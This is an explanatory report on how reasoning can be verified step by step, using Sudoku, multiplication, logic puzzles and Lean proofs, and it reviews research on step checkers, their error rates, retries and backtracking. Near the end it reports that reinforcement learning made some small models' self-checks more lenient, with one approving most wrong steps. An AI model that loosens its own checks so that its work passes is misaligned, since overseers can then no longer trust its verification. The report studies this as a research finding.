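If a solver can make wrong moves that pass the check, it needs to be able to undo them. Most worked solutions show only the successful path, so training on them gives a model few examples of recovery. In *Search, Fail, Recover*, Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on both successful and failed paths.

The model first trained on correct solutions to 4×4 puzzles, with one new digit per step. It then continued from partly solved grids while a program checked its moves. Each move had to leave the given digits unchanged, break no row, column or block rule, and fill exactly one empty cell. These checks test only whether a move follows the rules, so the program would accept a wrong 2 that broke no rule, and the mistake would show up only when a later move failed.

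The researchers turned each failure into a training example. If the model left the correct path at step 2 but first broke a rule at step 4, the example shows the whole failed path, followed by an instruction to return to step 1. When the model backtracks while solving, the software replaces the abandoned steps with a short note on what went wrong, so the model is less likely to repeat them. Training starts near the end of each puzzle, where little can go wrong, and gradually moves back to the beginning.

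| Puzzles solved | Before training | Trained on correct solutions only | Trained with failures and backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4, mixed difficulty | 11% | 65% | 82% |
| 4×4, hardest level | 0% | 48% | 66% |

A second task separates legal moves from good ones more clearly. The model has to find its way through a network of points but is shown only the moves available from its current point. A legal move can still lead to a dead end several moves later. A smaller Qwen model reached the goal 3.8% of the time when trained only on correct paths, and 76.5% of the time when its training included failures. Training on failures also works for models built only for Sudoku. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026), a small model trained on a solving program's record of its guesses and failed branches completed 97.5% of 9×9 grids.

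Beresnev and colleagues also tried adding a written reason to every placement. They gave a larger model, Qwen3-32B, each pair of consecutive grids and asked it to explain why the new digit was the only valid option. Adding these explanations to the training data lowered the solve rate from 82% to 58% on the mixed puzzles and from 66% to 34% on the hardest ones. Models trained only on correct solutions got worse too.

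This does not show that justifying placements is a bad idea, because the program checked only the grids and nobody checked the reasons. A step could pass even if its explanation claimed that a digit was forced when the visible digits left another candidate open. A checker could catch that mistake by requiring a naked or hidden single and confirming it, at least on puzzles that singles can solve. The researchers list checks on the quality of the reasons as future work.

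### What this means for the first premise

The argument's first premise was that correct steps add up to a correct whole. In Sudoku, whether this is true depends on what "correct" means. If every step is forced, the premise holds, and every digit in a partial grid is also right. If every step leaves the grid solvable, the premise still holds, because a full grid that is solvable is already a solution. If the steps only follow the rules, a full grid is still right, but a partial one may already be impossible to complete.

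The strength of the guarantee also affects the second premise. Looking for repeats takes almost no work but misses the wrong 2. Testing whether the grid can still be solved catches it, but in general requires solving the puzzle. Asking the solver for a short reason avoids both problems whenever such a reason exists. For the 1 in row 1, column 3, the reason is a single sentence about columns 1 and 4. No valid argument from the givens could show that the 2 must go there.

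## What makes a step in ordinary reasoning checkable

Anyone who knows the rules of Sudoku can confirm a short reason for a digit by looking at the grid. Most reasoning has no printed grid and no agreed list of rules. A line in a budget, a legal opinion or a maths solution may depend on something the writer mentioned three pages earlier or never mentioned at all. A checker can judge such steps one at a time, and trust the result, only if four conditions hold:

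1. Each step names its premises, meaning the facts and earlier results it starts from.
2. Each step names the rule that leads from those premises to its conclusion, or makes the rule obvious.
3. The check is cheap and needs little context beyond the premises.
4. The steps together yield the conclusion.

### A multiplication with one slip

To multiply 47 by 36 on paper, most people work out 47 × 30 = 1,410 and 47 × 6 = 282, then add them to get 1,692. Suppose someone writes 272 instead of 282. With every premise written out, the calculation looks like this:

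```
1.                  One factor is 47.
2.                  The other factor is 36.
3. (from 2)         36 = 30 + 6
4. (from 1)         47 × 30 = 1,410
5. (from 1)         47 × 6 = 272
6. (from 3, 4, 5)   47 × 36 = 1,410 + 272 = 1,682
```

Line 5 is wrong, but line 6 follows correctly from the lines it cites, so a checker who compares each line with its stated premises finds one error, at line 5. The calculation meets all four conditions. Each line lists what it uses, the rules are those of arithmetic, no line takes more than a few seconds to check, and line 3 ensures that the two partial products make up the whole.

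People usually leave out line 3. If the solver had split 36 into 30 and 5, the lines 47 × 30 = 1,410, 47 × 5 = 235 and 1,410 + 235 = 1,645 would all be correct, but the answer would still be wrong.

Multiplying 47 by 6 again would check line 5, but it takes as much work as doing it the first time. Casting out nines is quicker. It replaces each number with its remainder after division by 9, which is found by adding the digits repeatedly until one is left and counting 9 as 0. Here 47 gives 11 and then 2, and 36 gives 9, which counts as 0, so the product of 47 and 36 must give 2 × 0 = 0. The wrong answer, 1,682, gives 17 and then 8, so it fails.

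But 1,962 passes, because its digits add up to 18 and then 9. Swapping two digits always changes a number by a multiple of 9 (here 270), which the test cannot detect. In this example it would also miss a misreading of the 47, since every multiple of 36 gives 0. The test is complete but not sound, since about one in nine random wrong answers will pass.

Running the test on each line also shows where the error is. Line 5 fails because 2 × 6 = 12, which reduces to 3, but 272 reduces to 2. Lines 4 and 6 pass.

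### Why a total hides its errors

Rule violations in a Sudoku grid are visible in the grid itself. If a row has two 4s, a reader can spot them without knowing how the solver put them there. But to see that 1,682 is not the product of 47 and 36, the reader has to redo some of the multiplication.

A finished Sudoku grid still contains every digit that the rules apply to, while a total replaces its inputs with a single number. The grid's checks also overlap more, because each digit is checked in its row, column and box, while each partial product appears in only one sum. Casting out nines partly makes up for this by providing a second, cruder check on the result.

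A reasoning step written in prose usually can't be checked on its own. To judge a sentence such as "the company therefore qualifies for the exemption", a reader has to find the facts and the rule behind it.

### Steps that cite their premises

One remedy is to make the writer list the premises. In *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023) designed a format called Natural Program that looks much like the six lines above. The model numbers the facts in the question, then writes its reasoning as further numbered steps, each of which cites the facts and earlier steps it uses. When a model checks a step, it is given only that step and the statements it cites.

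The researchers wanted to check steps because a correct answer can come from bad reasoning. In one of their examples, a model had to find the difference between the chance of rolling more than 3 on a die and the chance of rolling two even numbers in a row. It calculated these as 1/3 and 1/12 instead of 1/2 and 1/4, but still got the correct difference, 1/4.

The experiments used GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, so the scores are out of date, but the comparison between methods is still useful. On each of six sets of problems, the model judged 50 valid and 50 flawed examples.

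| What the model saw | Valid reasoning passed | Flawed reasoning caught | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole solution at once | 97% | 7% | 52% |
| One step, with all the facts and earlier steps | 66% | 48% | 57% |
| One step, with only the premises it cites | 85% | 54% | 69% |

When shown whole solutions, GPT-3.5 approved nearly all of them. Splitting the solutions into steps raised its average score by 5 points, and removing irrelevant statements from the context raised it by another 12.

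Accuracy was 51% with or without the method on a task where the model had to join the last letters of a list of words. Ling and colleagues suspect the method made no difference because each step in that task depends on all the previous ones, so there was little context to remove.

Citations also introduce new errors. In one problem, 0.81 inches of rain fell in March and 0.35 inches less in April. The model correctly calculated 0.81 − 0.35 = 0.46 but cited only the second fact, so the check rejected the step. Rejections like this are partly why filtering out solutions that failed the check slightly lowered the accuracy of the final answers.

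### How large a step should be

A checker also has to decide how much to check at once. In *Graph of Verification*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) treat the size of each block to be checked and the amount of context as separate choices. They draw the reasoning as a graph, with an arrow from each statement to the statements that depend on it, and check a statement only after everything it depends on has passed.

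The graph also shows which steps affect the answer. In one of their examples, a shop buys 4,000 gallons of milk at $3.50 a gallon and returns the two-fifths that have gone sour. The solution first correctly calculates the full bill as $14,000, but no arrow leads from the bill to the refund, so a mistake in the bill would not have changed the refund. The solution then gives two-fifths of 4,000 as 800 instead of 1,600, which halves the refund from $5,600 to $2,800.

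For arithmetic, checking the smallest possible blocks worked best. Fang and colleagues started with a row of four-digit numbers, added each pair of neighbours to make a shorter row, and repeated this until one number was left, forming a triangle. Eight starting numbers require 28 additions. Half of the triangles had one wrong digit in one of the sums. They scored each method from 0 to 100, and a checker scored high only if it both passed correct triangles and located the errors in the others. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, scored 49.5 when it checked the whole triangle at once and 98.1 when it checked each addition separately. They had told the model to examine every equation in the whole-triangle check too, and its written reports looked as if it had.

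For prose, they used whole paragraphs as blocks and gave the model all the earlier paragraphs as context. The test material was ProcessBench, a collection of model-written maths solutions in which people have marked the first wrong paragraph. These are the results for Qwen2.5-32B:

| Problems | First error located: whole solution | First error located: by paragraph | Correct solutions passed: whole solution | Correct solutions passed: by paragraph |
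|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary school | 43.0% | 66.6% | 97.9% | 94.3% |
| Secondary school competition | 33.3% | 61.4% | 95.6% | 89.1% |
| Olympiad | 22.4% | 55.0% | 90.0% | 79.9% |

Checking by paragraph found far more errors, but it also rejected more correct solutions, especially on the hardest problems.

Giving the model everything that came before seems to conflict with the results of Ling and colleagues, who did better with less context. The difference may lie in who identifies the premises. In Natural Program, the writer cites them while reasoning. Ordinary prose has no such citations, so a checker that uses only the relevant premises must identify them afterwards. A method called PARC does this. With the same Qwen model, it scored 70.0 on the primary school problems, compared with 59.8 for the whole-solution check and 78.1 for the paragraph method. Fang and colleagues think that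 PARC sometimes picks the wrong premises. Because its code was not available, they took its scores from its developers' published replies to reviewers, so the comparison is only approximate.

### Translating steps into logic

In all of these methods, a language model decides whether a step follows. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a solver, a program that checks whether one logical formula follows from others. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, translates each step into a formula. If the formula neither follows from the earlier ones nor contradicts them, the model looks for a missing premise in the question, the source document or common knowledge, and the solver checks again.

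Their example asks whether Charlie, born in 2005 and living with his parent Bob, qualifies for a benefit in 2023:

1. "Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob" comes straight from the question.
2. "Charlie is at most 18 in 2023" does not follow from the birth year until the model adds a common-sense premise, that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth.
3. "A child who is 18 or younger and lives with a parent qualifies" follows from the source document, which sets the limit at under 21.
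4. "Charlie qualifies" then follows from the first three steps.

A step can fail by being untranslatable, by contradicting what came before, or by being ungrounded, meaning that the model found no acceptable premise to support it. If the second step had put Charlie's age at "at most 15", it should have failed as ungrounded. Feng and colleagues call this a contradiction, but a person who is at most 15 is also at most 18, so the two statements are compatible. Like a Sudoku digit that repeats nothing, the claim is consistent with what is known so far but unsupported by it.

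Most of the reasoning they tested left premises unstated. With the search for missing premises turned off, no more than 3.3% of solutions passed on any of the three sets of questions. With it turned on, many more passed:

| Questions | Solutions that passed | Right answers among those that passed | Right answers among those that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles with the rules written out | 45% | 94% | 61% |
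| Tax law | 15% | 87% | 79% |
| Biomedical research | 25% | 84% | 80% |

The last column is calculated from the paper's other figures. Passing the check was strong evidence of a right answer on the logic puzzles but weak evidence on the biomedical questions. Most solutions to the biomedical questions failed the check, even though about 80% of the failed solutions had the right answer. The scores are for final answers, so they measure the quality of the steps only indirectly.

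When the model could also revise its reasoning after seeing why it had failed, pass rates rose by 8 to 15 points, but overall accuracy changed by less than two points in either direction. The model had mostly learned to write reasoning that the solver could verify.

### Feedback after every deduction

*SymStep* (Usmanova, Gao and colleagues, 2026) checks each claim before the model makes the next one. Its main tests are logic puzzles. For example, three people each have a different pet and a different colour of house, and the clues determine who has what. On each turn the model makes one claim in a fixed format, such as "Alice, pet, Cat". A program keeps a table of the remaining possibilities, rejects any claim that conflicts with the table and fills in whatever follows from an accepted claim.

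But the program does not have the clues. In one puzzle, Bob has the blue house and Alice has the red one. Once the model has placed Bob, the table still allows red or green for Alice, so the program would accept green. It could also accept a complete table that contradicts the clues, just as a valid Sudoku grid can contradict the givens. Usmanova and colleagues acknowledge this gap and rely on the model to make only claims that the clues support.

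Claude Haiku, a small model, solved 12 of 14 puzzles this way, and all 14 when the program also pointed out which unsettled item had the fewest options left. To separate the effects of these hints and the checks, the researchers ran six puzzles three times each. With hints but no reports of contradictions, Haiku solved the puzzle in all 18 runs. With reports but no hints, it solved 13 and got stuck in the other five without making a false claim. Rejecting bad moves did not help Haiku find good ones, which was also true of GPT-5.5 and its Sudoku checker.

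The same model solved none of the 14 puzzles with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, but this result may be unreliable. A larger model's scores of zero turned out to come from a program that could not read its answers, and some of these puzzles are small, with only three people. The fixed format can also lower accuracy. On 35 algebra questions, Haiku got 89% right with ordinary reasoning and 66% when it made one checked claim at a time.

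### Computer-checked proof

Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, applies the four conditions as strictly as possible. Every inference must follow from stated premises by a fixed rule, and a program checks that it does. Lean accepts a proof only if it establishes the exact theorem written at the top, and rejects it if it skips a case. Anyone can therefore rely on OpenAI's 2026 Lean proofs without following the arguments.

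People still have to read the theorem and its definitions to rule out the mistranslations that Gasarch worried about. They also have to check its assumptions, because if these contradict each other, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion, just as every digit counts as forced in a Sudoku grid with no solution.

Reading one theorem carefully is manageable, but reading one for every step of an ordinary solution is much more work. *Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) shows how often translating steps into theorems goes wrong. They took 43,652 steps from a model's solutions to competition problems and had GPT-4o write a Lean statement for each step that needed checking. This produced 30,809 valid statements, and an automatic prover proved 81% of them. But when a second model compared the statements with the original steps, it rated 19% as poor matches.

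A step can pass the check even if it is mistranslated into Lean. One problem concerns the six-digit number 21420N, where N is the last digit. The solution gives the usual test for divisibility by 3, but the Lean statement uses 21,420 + N instead of 214,200 + N. The prover proved this statement about the wrong number, though the error did no harm because both numbers leave the same remainder when divided by 3.

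Mistranslation can also make a correct step fail. The instructions given to GPT-4o include a worked example that appears to contain such an error. The original step sets x = 2 and correctly concludes that a = −3. The Lean version sets x = 3, which would make a equal to −5/3, so no prover could prove that a = −3.

A failed proof is therefore only weak evidence of a mistake. The statement may be a bad translation of the step, or the prover may have needed more than the 16 attempts it was allowed. Of the steps it failed to prove, 40% came from solutions with the right final answer.

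### Errors that get past the checks

Some errors remain even when the translation is accurate. Dividing both sides of x² = 3x by x gives x = 3, and substituting 3 back into the equation confirms that it is a solution. But the division is valid only if x is not 0. This premise is never written down, and it excludes the other solution, x = 0.

A method that looks for missing premises could make this worse. The premise "x is not 0" contradicts nothing established so far and makes the step follow, so a search like VeriCoT's might add it. Feng and colleagues have a model judge the premises afterwards to catch unreasonable ones. On the tax-law questions, the model rated about one in six of the common-sense premises unacceptable.

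An assumption is easier to catch when the writer states it, even in passing. Fang and colleagues describe a solution to a problem about buying snowshoes for six dogs at $12 a pair. The solution counts 24 legs, includes the line "each pair of snowshoes is for one leg" and arrives at $288. The right answer is $144, because a pair covers two legs. The model missed the mistake when it read the whole solution but caught it when it judged that paragraph separately. If the solution had gone directly from 24 legs to 24 pairs, the model would have had to infer the assumption.

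The rule can also be wrong. In another example from the same researchers, a runner in sixth place moves ahead two places, and the solution calculates 6 + 2 = 8. The sum is correct, but the runner is now in fourth place. A checker that tests only the arithmetic would pass the step.

Reasoning can also be valid but answer the wrong question. In a problem from Ling and colleagues, Melanie has 10 quarters and 17 pennies, then receives 27 pennies and another 19 pennies. Asked how many pennies she has, the model converted the quarters into 250 pennies, which leads to a total of 313 instead of 63. The arithmetic is correct, and Ling and colleagues' check did not detect the misreading. Fang and colleagues end some of their examples by checking whether the result answers the problem. That would catch a solution that stopped too early, but perhaps not this one, since 313 is a number of pennies.

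### Does splitting make checking easier?

The argument's second premise holds up well when the rules are explicit. Checking one addition is easier than checking 28, and a solver can determine whether each step in a logic puzzle is valid once the steps are in the right form.

For prose, the evidence supports the weaker claim that models judge a paragraph more accurately than a whole solution, but it does not show that they do less work overall. Checking the primary school solutions by paragraph took 3.6 times as much work as checking each solution in one go, and checking the number triangles one addition at a time took 9.5 times as much. Part of the extra work is rereading. If each check includes everything before it, checking ten paragraphs of equal length means reading the equivalent of 55 paragraphs instead of ten. The extra work may be worth it, since checking in one go missed most of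 the errors. But Fang and colleagues did not let the whole-solution check do an equal amount of work, for example by reading each solution several times, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra work.

Splitting an argument into steps also moves some of the work from judging each step to finding what it depends on. A step is easier to check than the whole argument if its premises are on the page and everyone accepts the rule it uses. Otherwise, a short step can require as much knowledge as the full argument. Anyone can see that a pair of snowshoes covers two legs, but a reader needs medical expertise to judge whether a drug that helped patients in their forties will also help patients in their eighties.

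## How accurate a step checker has to be

A checker will sometimes misjudge even a step that is easy to check. The argument's third premise is that these errors are rare enough. How rare they must be depends on what happens after a rejection. In the simplest case, the reasoner redoes each rejected step until the checker accepts it.

### When an imperfect checker helps

Let m be the chance that a proposed step is right, a the false acceptance rate (the share of wrong steps that pass) and r the false rejection rate (the share of right steps that fail). Suppose m = 0.9, a = 0.2 and r = 0.1. Of every 1,000 proposed steps, 900 are right, and the checker passes 810 of those. It also passes 20 of the 100 wrong ones. So 810 of the 830 accepted steps are right, which is 97.6%, compared with 90% before checking. If every retry is a fresh attempt with the same chances, the general formula is:

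```
share of accepted steps that are right = m(1 − r) / [m(1 − r) + (1 − m)a]
```

Checking helps when this share is greater than m. Dividing both sides by m and clearing the fraction gives (1 − m)(1 − r) > (1 − m)a, which simplifies to a + r < 1. The checker only has to pass right steps at a higher rate than wrong ones. A checker that tossed a coin would pass both at the same rate, so its a + r would be 1. The condition doesn't involve m, so it is the same for good and bad reasoners.

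Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, proved that the condition also holds for a whole chain of steps, given unlimited attempts. Their proof counts a step as right if a correct answer is still possible after it, which in Sudoku means the step leaves a solvable state. Their printed definitions of the error rates read as shares of all steps, but their proofs use false rejections as a share of right steps and false acceptances as a share of wrong steps, as this report does. Their measurements must do the same, since one model has a false acceptance rate of 75% even though only 32% of its steps were wrong.

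The gain per step looks small, but it compounds over many steps. Without checks, a 50-step task succeeds with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. With a checker that misses a fifth of all errors, it succeeds about 30% of the time, nearly 60 times as often. The checker accepts 83% of attempts, so completing the task takes about 60 attempts instead of 50.

### Which errors matter more

The same formula shows what happens to the 50-step task when the checker gets better or worse:

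| False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Success over 50 steps | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 30% | 60 |
| 20% | 0% | 33% | 54 |
| 20% | 50% | 11% | 106 |
| 10% | 10% | 54% | 61 |
| 1.7% | 10% | 90% | 62 |

Halving false acceptances nearly doubles the success rate, while eliminating false rejections barely improves it. The reasoner moves on after a false acceptance, so the mistake is permanent. A false rejection mainly means another attempt, although each extra attempt is another chance for a wrong step to get through.

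In the last row, for a 90% chance of completing 50 steps, the checker can pass only about one wrong step in 60. For the same chance of completing 500 steps, it can pass only about one in 600.

A reasoner cannot make up for false acceptances by trying more often. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan studied models that rewrite a program until it passes a set of tests in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). Retrying does not make the tests better at catching faulty programs, so the tests limit accuracy however much computing power is available. When the researchers penalized faulty programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

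### When retries repeat the same mistake

The formula treats every retry as independent, but a reasoner who gets a step wrong may well get it wrong again. Suppose the reasoner always makes the same mistake on one step in ten and gets the others right. The checker passes each wrong attempt with probability 0.2, so the mistake gets through after five attempts on average. Every such step ends up wrong, and the success rate over 50 steps is back at 0.5%. A checker that always gave the same verdict on the same step would block most of these mistakes permanently. The reasoner would then get stuck, which would make it obvious that something was wrong.

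Retries can also become less accurate without being exact repeats. If each rejection halves the chance that the next attempt is correct, 90.4% of steps in the running example end up correct, and success over 50 steps is about 0.6%. Yu and colleagues analyze this case in an appendix and derive a stricter condition that guarantees an improvement. The condition mainly limits false rejections, because each one replaces a correct step with a less reliable attempt.

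The largest test of repeated attempts used voting instead of a separate checker. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1-mini solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, the model received the current position and a general strategy, and the system collected answers until one answer led by three votes. If the model made independent errors once in 1,000 attempts, a wrong move would win the vote about once in a billion steps.

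The system made every move correctly, but the errors in individual votes were not independent. Meyerson and colleagues calculated that the first two votes should both be wrong on no more than one or two steps in the run. When they accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, both votes were wrong much more often. Discarding those answers reduced shared errors, but one step still took 18 rounds of voting.

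### Asking the checker again

Several verdicts on each step can be much better than one, if their errors are independent. Suppose the checker in the running example judges each step three times, and the step passes only if all three verdicts are favourable. The false acceptance rate falls from 20% to 0.8%, while the false rejection rate rises from 10% to 27%. The success rate over 50 steps rises to 94%, and completing them takes about 76 attempts. Taking a majority of the three verdicts would give a success rate of only 55%, because it accepts more wrong steps.

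However, checkers also repeat their mistakes. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) measured a checker's errors on groups of eight answers that a small Qwen model gave to the same question. The errors had a correlation of 0.53, so the eight answers gave about as much information about the checker's errors as 1.7 independent answers would. The correlation was close to zero when the checker only had to ignore formatting, but high for answers such as fractions and square roots. A checker that misreads a correct answer of this kind will probably misread it again on the retry.

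*A Model-Conditional Audit of Decision-Valid Quotienting for Repeated LLM Verifiers* (2026) simulates how shared errors affect a majority vote of five verdicts. A single verdict is 66% accurate, averaged over right and wrong items. Five independent verdicts raise accuracy to 77%, but five that share a source of error raise it to only 71%. In the worst case, with errors deliberately aligned, accuracy falls to 65%, slightly below that of one verdict.

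### Repairing a step instead of redoing it

Some systems edit a rejected step instead of starting it over, which creates a risk of breaking a step that was right. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) states that editing helps only if the share of steps that are wrong, caught and fixed exceeds the share that are right, wrongly flagged and broken.

With the same checker as before, suppose that half of all repairs to wrong steps succeed. Those repairs fix 4% of all steps. The checker also flags 9% of all steps by mistake, so repairs help overall only if they break fewer than 44% of these right steps. If the reasoner gets 99% of steps right, there are far fewer wrong steps to fix, and the limit falls to about 4%. Repeated corrections prompted by the checker can therefore make a good reasoner less accurate. Independent retries avoid this problem, because a fresh attempt at a right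 step is no more likely to fail than the original was.

### False alarms across many checks

A person checking a finished Sudoku usually accepts or rejects the whole grid, which makes false rejections matter much more. Suppose someone checks the 27 units independently and has a 1% chance of failing each valid one by mistake. A correct grid passes all 27 checks with probability 0.99²⁷, or 76%, so the checker rejects 24% of correct grids. At the same error rate, the checker would reject 95% of correct 100×100 grids, which have 300 units. To reject only 1% of correct 9×9 grids, the checker would need a false alarm rate of about 0.04% per unit.

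Because units overlap, an invalid grid always has at least two faulty units. If it has exactly two, a checker who misses one faulty unit in five misses both only 4% of the time. Rechecking every unit that fails, and rejecting the grid only if some unit fails twice, would reduce wrong rejections from 24% to about 0.3%, but it would raise the chance of missing an error that affects two units from 4% to 13%.

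The 24% figure assumes that the checker's errors are independent. *Data Gluttony* (2025) explains, for statistical tests, that dependence between tests changes how false alarms cluster but not their average number. The average here is 0.27 false alarms per correct grid. If the checker misreads one digit, it may raise false alarms for that digit's row, column and block together, so fewer correct grids fail but each failure involves more alarms. In the extreme case where all 27 verdicts go wrong together, the checker rejects only 1% of correct grids.

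Long reasoning has the same problem when there are no retries. If every step must pass, a checker that wrongly rejects 10% of correct steps would accept only 0.5% of correct 50-step solutions. This may partly explain why Fang and colleagues' paragraph-by-paragraph checks rejected more correct solutions than whole-solution checks did.

### Tiny models that check their own steps

Yu and colleagues tested their theory on very small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. The models had 1, 4 or 16 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and used no ordinary language. In Sudoku, each step filled one or more empty cells. In multiplication, each step removed a digit from one factor and added its contribution to a running total. For example, 47 × 36 + 0 might become 47 × 30 + 282 and then 47 × 0 + 1,692.

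The researchers first trained the models on worked solutions. They then had the models propose steps, labelled these steps with a program, and trained the same models to predict the labels. Some models learned to judge the whole step, and others learned to judge each Sudoku cell or small calculation separately. For Sudoku, the program marked repeated digits and changes to existing digits as wrong. It marked an incorrect digit as right if the digit broke no rule, so "right" was a weaker standard here than in the theorem.

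There were two ways to respond to a rejection. With retrying, the model stayed at the same state and tried again. With trace-back, it also gave up on a state after four rejected attempts and returned to an earlier one. These are the results for the 16M model on hard problems, meaning Sudokus with 36 to 53 empty cells and multiplications where the larger factor had six to eight digits:

| Task and type of verdict | Right answers, no checks | With retries | With trace-back | False acceptances, with retries | False rejections, with retries |
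|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, whole step | 50.1% | 53.1% | 54.8% | 50.5% | 4.3% |
| Sudoku, each cell | 46.9% | 57.9% | 70.7% | 15.4% | 0.1% |
| Multiplication, whole step | 65.2% | 76.7% | 74.9% | 1.4% | 13.9% |
| Multiplication, each calculation | 65.9% | 76.4% | 73.5% | 2.5% | 7.0% |

Separate verdicts for each cell made the Sudoku checker much more accurate, and both kinds of reflection then helped more. In multiplication, the type of verdict made little difference. The paper gives no error bars, because repeating the training would have taken months, so gaps of a point or two may be due to chance.

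Learning to check often improved the models even when they did not use the checks. On hard multiplication, the 1M model's score rose from 2% to 53% after it learned to give whole-step verdicts. Yu and colleagues think learning to recognise errors improved the model's internal representation of the problem. The model also went through the worked solutions again during this training, so extra practice may explain some of the gain.

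That model did worse when it used its checks, falling from 53% to 45% with retries. Its false acceptance rate was 4% and its false rejection rate 38%, so a + r was well below 1 and retries should have helped. The retries were probably worse than the first attempts. In multiplication, the software first took the model's most probable step but sampled more randomly after a rejection, so each false rejection replaced the model's best guess with a less reliable one.

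Even where retries helped, the formula overestimated accuracy. On hard multiplication, the 4M model with whole-step verdicts proposed a correct step 78% of the time. Its false acceptance rate was 2.4% and its false rejection rate was 23.6%. By the formula, 99% of accepted steps should be correct. Since an eight-digit factor takes only about eight steps, at least 90% of answers should be correct too, but the model got only 62% right. Its mistakes probably clustered on steps it kept getting wrong, and its checking also stopped after 64 steps.

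The checkers were much less reliable on problems larger than those in training. When a factor had nine or ten digits, the 16M model rejected 86% of correct steps in its whole-step verdicts, and retries raised its score only from 1.1% to 1.3%.

### Why trace-back helped in Sudoku

Once a wrong step has passed the checker, retrying cannot fix it, but trace-back can if the steps that follow fail often enough to send the solver back. Yu and colleagues proved that trace-back beats retrying on sufficiently long problems if and only if the checker rejects attempts from wrong states more often than attempts from right ones, and the solver makes enough attempts at each state.

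The checker in the running example rejects 17% of attempts from a right state. If it also rejects 80% of attempts from a wrong state, and the solver makes up to four attempts at each state, their formulas give a success rate of about 92% over 50 steps, compared with 30% for retrying. Most of the remaining failures come from mistakes near the end, when few later steps are left to expose them. Too many attempts can also do harm. With six per state, more than one wrong continuation would pass the checker at each level on average, and the search could follow a wrong path all the way to an answer.

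In Sudoku, a wrong state tends to become detectable later. If the grid already contains a repeated digit, every later grid contains it too, so the checker has another chance to detect it. If the wrong digit breaks no rule, the solver eventually runs out of legal moves. The 4M model with per-cell verdicts benefited most, going from 5% to 17% with retries and to 46% with trace-back.

A wrong total in multiplication causes no such trouble. If the model writes 47 × 30 + 272 instead of 47 × 30 + 282, the next step correctly adds 1,410 and 272 to get 1,682. That step passes because the checker compares each expression only with the one before. The checker is therefore not especially likely to reject steps that follow the mistake, and trace-back mostly makes the model abandon good work.

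Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) offer search length as another explanation in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*. They compared small transformers trained to backtrack with others that produced many separate solutions, from which a program picked a correct one. With equal computing power, backtracking did better on Sudoku but worse on CountDown, a game where the player combines four numbers to reach a target. CountDown takes only three operations, whereas their hard Sudokus had 50 to 60 empty cells.

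To test this, Qin and colleagues joined two CountDown games into a longer one, and the advantage of separate attempts shrank or disappeared. When they filled in ten more cells of each Sudoku, the advantage of backtracking shrank for the larger model, though the result for the smaller one was unclear. Length therefore seems to matter even within a single game. It may also have contributed to Yu and colleagues' results, since their multiplications needed few steps. But the CountDown models were also handicapped because they learned to backtrack from a program whose search solved only 57% of the games, and they copied its inefficient way of searching.

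Trace-back also helps with checkers that give scores instead of verdicts. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where a program has to write a random string of a's and b's. If the checker slightly overrates strings that end in a, a program that only adds letters writes too many a's, and the distortion grows with the length of the string. The paper's method sometimes deletes the last letter, and is more likely to do so when the current string has a high score. The program therefore enters overrated strings too often but also leaves them too often, and the two effects cancel. This takes extra time, which in the paper's strongest guarantee grows at least with the square of the length.

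In another of their examples, every score arrives one step late. A late score is useless for choosing the current step, but it can show that the previous step was bad. It therefore helps only a solver who can go back. The repeat check in Sudoku often works this way.

Even when the solver can go back, false rejections must be limited because they can send it away from a correct path. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) proves that a simplified model of this kind of search remains efficient if the solver wrongly flags correct steps only a limited number of times.

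### Training can make a checker more lenient

Yu and colleagues then trained their models with reinforcement learning, rewarding them only for correct final answers. This usually improved accuracy on hard problems of the kinds seen in training, but improved it little on larger ones. After this training, the false rejection rate of the models' checks fell by more than five percentage points in 25 cases, and in 20 of these the false acceptance rate rose.

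The 4M model with whole-step verdicts is an extreme case. On hard multiplication, its false rejection rate with retries fell from 23.6% to 1.8%, while its false acceptance rate rose from 2.4% to 55.5%. It had mostly learned to approve steps, yet its share of right answers rose from 62% to 77%. This was partly because it got better at proposing steps, with 90% right instead of 78%, and partly because it wasted fewer of its limited attempts on steps that were already right. Yu and colleagues add that a model can easily learn to be more lenient, because this takes only a small change to its output layer.

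In a separate experiment, the 4M multiplication model could choose whether to check each step, and whenever it did, a program replaced its verdict with one generated at fixed error rates. The false acceptance rate was always 10%. With a false rejection rate of 10%, the model was checking 59.8% of its steps by the end of training. With a false rejection rate of 40%, it stopped checking altogether. The two error rates then added up to only 0.5, so checking would still have made its answers more accurate with unlimited independent retries, but the model was trained under a limited budget.

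## Whether language models can carry out the checks

A model can check its own work, another model can check it, or a program can check it and report which rule the answer breaks. Puzzles are good for comparing these methods because a program's verdict on a finished puzzle is always right, so researchers can count how often a model's verdict is wrong.

### Models checking their own grids

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, tested whether models could pick out their own correct Sudoku grids. For each of 288 4×4 puzzles, a model wrote 128 solutions and then judged each one, with explicit instructions for checking the rows, columns and blocks. The researchers discarded the solutions that got poor verdicts and measured how much the accuracy of the rest improved. These are the results for the Qwen-2 models:

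| Parameters | Correct grids before filtering | Correct grids after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| 1.5 billion | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| 7 billion | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| 72 billion | 8.8% | 25.8% |

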